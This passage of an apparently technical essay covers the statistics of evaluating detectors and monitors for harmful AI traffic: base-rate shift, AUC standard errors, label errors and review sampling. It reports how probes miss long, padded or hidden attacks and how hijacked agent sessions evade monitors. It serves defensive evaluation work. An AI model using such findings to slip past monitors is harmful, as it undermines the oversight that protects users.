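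New products can change both classes at once. Kramár and colleagues trained on harmless traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another. They also tested on very long prompts full of code, which were another such change. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones. Training on long prompts cut the miss rate on long attacks to 1.3% but multiplied the cost of training by 22. A probe that combined the tokens differently missed 3% of the long attacks after training only on short prompts. The base rate doesn't affect these miss rates because they are calculated from attacks alone.

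A pure base-rate shift therefore seems a reasonable approximation for the same product from one week to the next, when neither the users nor the detector has changed much. It is a poor approximation for the change from a purpose-built test set to real traffic, which readers have to account for themselves when they apply most published AUCs.

### Testing for a shift

Harmless cases are easier to check than harmful ones because, when harm is rare, the flag rate on real traffic is close to the false positive rate. Suppose one in 10,000 real cases is harmful, and a threshold flags 0.1% of harmless test cases but 0.3% of real traffic. Harmful cases are far too rare to explain the gap, so the scores of harmless cases must have shifted.

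A developer can move the threshold until the flag rate returns to the intended level, but this doesn't restore the detector's ability to rank cases. Abbasi and colleagues tried this in held-out areas of work, using 200 unlabelled sessions. The combined model's average false positive rate fell to between 22% and 31%, depending on the area. At a 2% attack rate, the sequence model caught only 12% to 27% of attacks after the same adjustment.

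Some methods use unlabelled traffic to estimate the base rate itself. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes one that needs only the new data and the detector's known error rates. In its simplest form, it solves for the base rate that would produce the observed share of flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

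This works if only the base rate has changed, but when harm is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the false positive rate. At a threshold of 3, detector A has a false positive rate of 0.135% on the test set. If that rate is 0.145% on real traffic and the true base rate is one in 10,000, the formula gives a base rate of about seven in 10,000, roughly seven times the true rate.

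A developer with a separate estimate of the base rate can check it against the scores. If only the base rate has changed, the average score over real traffic, after the odds correction, should equal the base rate used in the formula. In an example from Tasche, the assumed rate was 5%, but the corrected scores averaged 6%. They also implied an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.80 on the original data. No mixture of the two original classes could have produced the new scores, so more than the base rate had changed. A match would be weaker evidence that only the base rate had changed, because errors in the two classes can offset each other.

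With labelled data from several settings, van Amsterdam's rule gives a further test. If AUC stays the same while calibration changes as the odds correction predicts, that supports the view that only the base rate changed. If calibration stays the same while AUC changes, the mix of prompts has probably changed. If both stay the same, van Amsterdam argues, the settings hardly differed, so the result is weak evidence that the detector will work in a new one. Matching results from two test sets built in the same way from the same sources could easily be mistaken for independent confirmation.

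A team can't identify missed attacks from unlabelled traffic, so the practical alternative is to rewrite known attacks, pad them, translate them or hide them in long documents, and measure sensitivity on each version. The team can then report results separately for each kind of positive and negative, as Abbasi and colleagues recommend. Anyone who later learns the real mix can put those shares into the subtype formula for AUC, or average the error rates in the same way to project precision. Even without the real mix, the overall AUC must lie between the lowest and highest subtype AUCs, provided that real traffic contains no kind of case the team left out.

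## Whether rare cases can support the estimate

A team that distrusts purpose-built test sets could label a random sample of its own traffic instead. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 200,000 will contain about 20 harmful messages. Someone who accepts AUC as the right measure may still doubt that 20 harmful messages are enough to estimate it.

Several medical researchers have argued that AUC is misleading when events are rare. Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, tested whether the problem is the low rate or the small number of events. They used records of about three million mental health visits, 0.92% of which came shortly before a suicide attempt, to simulate datasets of 5,000 to a million visits at three event rates. They then fitted and cross-validated three kinds of model 2,500 times for each combination.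 Only the number of events mattered. With about 1,000 events, the bias in AUC was close to zero even at the lowest rate, 0.46%.

A team with a finished detector can manage with fewer positives. Minus and colleagues had trouble partly because they also trained their models on the small datasets. A logistic regression with 149 predictors and about 23 events had a true AUC of only 0.53, compared with 0.86 when trained on a million visits. If the detector is already fixed, the share of correctly ordered pairs in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of AUC however few positives there are, so the remaining problem is random error.

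### The standard error of AUC

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value when only the luck of sampling separates them. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for n₊ positives and n₋ negatives:

SE² = [AUC(1 − AUC) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − AUC²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − AUC²)] / (n₊ n₋)

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Both depend on the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil suggest an approximation that needs only the AUC:

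Q₁ = AUC / (2 − AUC) and Q₂ = 2 AUC² / (1 + AUC)

For an AUC of 0.92, Q₂ − AUC² is 0.0353. When there are many negatives, the last term is much larger than the others and the formula reduces to SE² ≈ 0.0353 / n₊, which doesn't depend on the number of negatives.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error of an AUC of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 0.042 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 0.013 |
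| 2,000 | 100,000 | 0.004 |

AUC is the average, over the positives, of the share of negatives that each positive outscores. Adding negatives makes each share more precise, but the average still covers only 20 positives. Cutting the standard error to a tenth takes 100 times as many positives, or 2,000. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a random sample needs 20 million labelled messages to contain that many.

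Comparing two detectors is harder still. By the calculations of Hanley and McNeil, telling an AUC of 0.90 from one of 0.925 takes 960 positives and 960 negatives per detector, for an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test. With unlimited negatives, the same method still needs about 810 positives. (These figures assume separate samples. Running both detectors on the same cases takes fewer, because much of the luck is shared.)

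Establishing a rough lower bound on one detector's AUC takes fewer cases. Suppose the true AUC is 0.90 and the team wants a 95% confidence interval that stays above 0.85. According to *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022), about 100 positives and 100 negatives give a 50% chance of this, and about 200 of each give an 80% chance.

### Where the approximation fails

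Hanley and McNeil found that the shape of the score distributions made little difference to the standard error. It can make a large one when negatives vastly outnumber positives. Detectors A to D all have an AUC of about 0.92, but with 20 positives and 100,000 negatives their true standard errors differ widely:

| Detector | True standard error |
|---|---|
| A | 0.029 |
| B | 0.027 |
| C | 0.001 |
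| D | 0.042 |

Under detector C, every harmful case outscores exactly 92% of harmless ones, so a single harmful case would be enough to estimate the AUC. Under detector D, some harmful cases outscore nearly all harmless ones and others outscore very few, so the average depends heavily on which harmful cases are in the sample. The approximation is about right for detector D and almost 50% too large for detector A.

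The DeLong method uses the observed spread of the shares instead of assuming a shape. Stata's *roctab*, a standard command for ROC analysis, uses it by default and offers Hanley and McNeil's formula as an option. The bootstrap also uses the observed data. It redraws cases from the sample with replacement, recomputes the AUC each time and takes the spread of the results as the standard error. Neither method can account for kinds of harm that the sample missed. If all 20 positives outscore every negative, both give a standard error of zero.

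Banks have the same difficulty with loan portfolios that contain few defaults. In the simulations in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), bootstrap intervals for the AUC were too narrow with 20 defaults or fewer. Intervals based on the normal distribution did better. With 15 defaults or fewer, they covered the true AUC less than 95% of the time, but they still worked reasonably well with about ten, though not always with five.

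Normal intervals have an additional problem because they are symmetric. With 20 positives, 0.92 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors runs from 0.84 to just above 1, the highest possible AUC. Hanley and McNeil predict when this will be a problem by calculating how many independent pairs, each with its own positive and negative, would give the same precision. Here the two million overlapping pairs give only as much precision as about 42 independent ones, of which we would expect 3.3 to be in the wrong order. They advise against a symmetric interval when the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs is below five, and reaching five takes about 30 positives.

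Later work found some intervals that were too wide and others that were too narrow. At a base rate of 1% and an AUC of 0.95, *Resolving power* (2023) reports a symmetric interval of 0.92 to 0.98 from the formula, which is wider than the simulated interval of 0.929 to 0.967. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) attributes overly narrow intervals partly to a formula that underestimates the variance, and adds that the formula doesn't suit tied scores. A standard error of 0.04 from 20 positives is therefore best read as a few hundredths.

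### False alarms at strict thresholds

When positives are rare, adding negatives does little to reduce the uncertainty in the AUC estimate, but measuring a low false positive rate requires many negatives. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent negatives is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about 5% when f is 0.1% and n is 3,000. So if a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless messages, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 0.1%.

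| Limit on the false positive rate | Negatives needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Even a good detector can easily fail this test. A detector whose actual false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 3,000 negatives. Estimating a rate near 0.1% to within about 10% requires around 100 false alarms, and therefore about 100,000 negatives.

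Gao uses the same formula to decide whether there is enough calibration data to set a threshold. In a test on web-browsing agents, one activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874 but only 23 independent negatives for calibration. Even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 29, so Gao set no threshold. The monitor therefore raised no false alarms, but Gao did not count this as a success.

The text model that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, which rules out only false-positive rates above about 0.4%. That limit is still reassuring at their 2% attack rate, but if one session in 10,000 were an attack, the model's precision could be as low as 2%.

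A shortage of positives makes sensitivity at a strict threshold imprecise. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, detector A catches 14% of harmful cases, so in a sample of 20 such cases it would catch none about one time in 20. Two of Gao's monitors each caught two of 38 positive cases at the 5% threshold, and the 95% interval for that sensitivity runs from 0.6% to 18%. Small samples therefore give the least support to the measures that suit a deployed detector, such as partial AUC or sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate.

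These bounds hold only if new harmless cases resemble the old ones. Gao used 100 harmless cases to set a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but the monitor then flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases. Chance alone would produce that many less than 0.2% of the time, so a shift within the harmless class is the more likely explanation.

### Cases that repeat one another

All of these formulas count independent cases. Twenty harmful messages from one persistent user are closer to one case than to twenty, because a detector that misses the first will probably miss the rest. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If cases come in groups of m, and the relevant quantity has a correlation of r within a group, then:

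effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1) r]

Suppose the 20 harmful messages came from four users who sent five each, with a correlation of 0.5 between messages from the same user. Together they provide about as much information as seven independent messages, and the standard error of the AUC rises from 0.042 to 0.073. Similarly, rewording one jailbreak a thousand times makes a test set look large, but it tests little more than that one jailbreak.

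The AgentDojo data that Abbasi and colleagues used has 2,686 sessions, but these fall into only 117 groups that share a user task, and a single model produced 81% of the hijacked sessions. AlignmentCheck with Llama had an AUROC of 0.930 on this data. Hanley and McNeil's formula, which treats every session as independent, gives an interval of about 0.920 to 0.940. Abbasi and colleagues resampled whole groups instead and got 0.909 to 0.951, which is about twice as wide. The formula's inaccuracy may explain part of the difference, but resampling single sessions would have made the interval too narrow.

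Duplicates can also appear in both the training and test data, which can inflate the score of a detector that has memorized them. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in the refusal test were also in the official training set. Removing them hardly changed the activation monitor's AUROC, which went from 0.934 to 0.942, but nobody could have known that without checking.

### Wrong labels

Suppose that a share a of the cases labelled harmful are really harmless, and that they score like any other harmless case. A random labelled positive is truly harmful with probability 1 − a, and then it outscores a random negative with probability AUC. Otherwise the comparison is between two harmless cases, which is a coin toss. So:

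measured AUC = (1 − a) × AUC + a/2

The share a depends on the base rate. If labellers recognise every harmful case but also mark a share e of harmless cases as harmful, then:

a = (1 − p)e / [(1 − p)e + p]

This is one minus the labellers' precision. Labellers are detectors too, so when harm is rare enough, their false positives outnumber their true positives. The next table assumes a true AUC of 0.92 and one wrong label per 1,000 harmless messages.

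| Base rate | Share of labelled positives that are harmless | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.1% | 0.92 |
| 1/100 | 9% | 0.88 |
| 1/1,000 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 1/10,000 | 91% | 0.54 |

Although the true AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, the measured one can depend on it heavily. Even when labellers are right about 99.9% of harmless messages, their mistakes can make a good detector look barely better than chance. The harmful messages they miss barely affect the negatives, since they make up at most one in 10,000 of them, but missing them does raise a, the share of messages labelled harmful that are actually harmless.

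Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive a general version with errors in both classes. They then turn it round to recover the true AUC from the measured one. With errors only among the positives, the correction is:

AUC = (measured AUC − a/2) / (1 − a)

They tested their corrections on twelve datasets in which up to 25% of the labelled positives were wrong. At 91%, the method breaks down because it divides by 0.09, which multiplies every error by 11. In the sample of 200,000 messages, labellers would mark about 220 as harmful, giving the measured AUC a standard error of about 0.02 and the corrected one a standard error of about 0.22. The team would also need a precise value for a, since using 0.90 would give an AUC of 0.88 and using 0.92 would give 0.98.

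Comparisons between detectors are more reliable. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that when unlabelled data stands in for the negatives, the detector with the higher expected score also has the higher true AUC. The formula in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), which covers errors in both classes, implies the same. But the measured gap between detectors is smaller than the true gap. At the lowest base rate in the table, a true difference of 0.02 is measured as 0.002, which is too small to detect with any realistic sample.

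Wrongly labelled cases may also not score like the rest, because text that fools a labeller often fools a detector. If the mislabelled messages outscored 95% of other harmless ones, the measured AUC at a base rate of one in 10,000 would be 0.95, above the true value. The AUC would then mostly measure whether the detector makes the same mistakes as the labellers, which is a particular risk when a language model supplies the labels.

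Detector developers report that wrong labels are common in safety benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) re-examined 1,420 cases in which its detector and a benchmark disagreed. It attributes 51.5% of these to benchmark errors and 45.6% to detector errors, and calls the rest controversial. Among the cases that the benchmark labelled harmful but the detector did not flag, it judges 77% to be mislabelled, including paraphrasing exercises and obvious exaggeration. *GLiGuard* (2026) also attributes a substantial share of its detector's apparent errors to ambiguous or wrong labels, though the detector also made real mistakes, such as flagging figurative uses of "burn it down".

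An audit that covers only the cases where the detector and the benchmark disagree overstates the detector's accuracy. Correcting a benchmark label can turn a failure into a success, but a case that both got wrong still counts as a success because nobody rechecks it.

When harm is rare, it makes more sense to recheck every labelled positive, regardless of the detector's output. The sample has only about 220 of them, of which 200 are mislabelled. If a second reviewer wrongly confirms one in ten of those mistakes, 20 mislabelled cases remain alongside the 20 real ones, and the measured AUC rises from 0.54 to 0.71. A third check that was equally accurate and made independent errors would raise it to 0.88.

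### Reviewing only flagged cases

Few teams label random traffic, because nearly all the messages they would label are harmless. They review the messages the detector flags instead, which biases the results. Suppose a team uses detector A with a threshold of 2, which flags half of the harmful messages, and reviews only the flagged messages. If it assumes that all the others are harmless, it counts only the harmful messages the detector caught, so sensitivity appears to be 100% and the AUC comes out at 0.99 instead of 0.92. If it drops the unreviewed messages, the only harmless messages left are those that scored above the threshold, and the AUC falls to 0.73.

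The remedy is to review some messages from every score band and weight each reviewed message by the number of messages it represents. The next table shows this method applied to a million messages scored by detector A, 100 of them harmful.

| Score | Harmful | Harmless | Share reviewed | Reviews | Harmful cases found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 16 | 1,350 | all | 1,366 | 16 |
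| 2 to 3 | 34 | 21,400 | 1 in 10 | 2,143 | 3.4 |
| 1 to 2 | 34 | 135,900 | 1 in 100 | 1,359 | 0.34 |
| Below 1 | 16 | 841,300 | 1 in 1,000 | 841 | 0.02 |

Sampling by band finds 20 harmful messages in about 5,700 reviews, while the same number of random reviews would usually find one or none. Each reviewed message counts as 10 messages if it comes from the second band, 100 if it comes from the third and 1,000 if it comes from the last. With these weights, the estimated numbers of harmful and harmless messages in each band are correct on average.

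The weights remove the bias. *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers* simulates medical studies that measure a marker in only a chosen subset of patients. Estimates of the difference between two AUCs that used the sampling probabilities were off by at most about 0.001, while the plain empirical estimates were off by 0.004 to 0.033.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single review. Half of the harmful messages in the table score below 2, and about 70% of the time the reviewers would find none of them. The team would then estimate that there were 50 harmful messages instead of 100, and that a threshold of 3 catches 32% of harm instead of 16%. The rest of the time, each harmful message they find there adds 100 or 1,000 to the estimate. A single wrong label in the lowest band has the same effect, so those labels are the most worth checking twice. Moving reviews from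 the top band to the lower ones would make the estimate of missed harm steadier, but the reviewers would find fewer harmful messages.

A team that draws its own sample knows the sampling probabilities, but medical researchers often have to guess them, for instance when doctors decide which patients get the definitive test. *Receiver operating characteristic curve analysis with non-ignorable missing disease status* (2024) covers the difficult case in which that decision is related to whether the patient has the disease. In one of its simulations, 95% intervals from inverse-probability weighting, the method used in the table, contained the true AUC only 87% of the time.

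Weighting cases also works better than discarding them when a balanced test set must match a realistic base rate. To move from a base rate of p₀ to p, Flores and colleagues weight each positive by p/p₀ and each negative by (1 − p)/(1 − p₀). To reach a 2% attack rate by discarding attacks, Abbasi and colleagues would have had to keep about 17 of their 831 attacks in each draw. An earlier version of their study did discard attacks, and its interval for the combined model's area under the precision-recall curve was 2.46 times as wide as the interval from weighting.

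### Estimating the base rate from flags

Most of these calculations need the base rate in real traffic, which it seems possible to get from the flag rate without extra work. Flags come from both classes, so the flag rate is p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate, where p is the base rate. Jain and colleagues use this identity in their corrections. Solving it for p gives the formula already used to test for a shift, (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

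Suppose the true base rate is one in 10,000 and detector A uses a threshold of 3. Underestimating the false positive rate by a hundredth of a percentage point then gives an estimated base rate of about seven in 10,000, and overestimating it by the same amount gives minus five in 10,000. If the true base rate is 5%, the same underestimate gives 5.06%, which is close enough.

At a base rate of one in 10,000, harmful messages account for about 0.0016 percentage points of a flag rate of 0.137%. The formula finds this small amount by subtracting one much larger number from another, so even a tiny relative error in the false positive rate can exceed it. To estimate the base rate to within half its value, the team would need to measure the false positive rate on about 84 million harmless messages. With a labelled random sample of that size, the team could estimate the base rate directly by counting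 the harmful messages.

Reviewing the flags works far better. Precision times the flag rate is the share of traffic that the detector correctly flags, so Jain and colleagues' formula for precision rearranges to:

p = precision × flag rate / sensitivity

This version doesn't use the false positive rate. Reviewing the 1,366 flagged messages out of a million would turn up about 16 harmful ones. Dividing 16 by the sensitivity of 15.9% gives an estimate of about 100 harmful messages per million, with a standard error of about 25%. Label errors also matter less here, because mislabeling one in 1,000 harmless messages as harmful would add only one or two to the count of 16.

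The weak point is now the sensitivity, which the team has to estimate from known attacks. If real attackers hide better than the ones in the test set, and the detector catches only half as many of them as the team believes, the estimated base rate will be half the true one, and the team could not detect the error from the flags alone.
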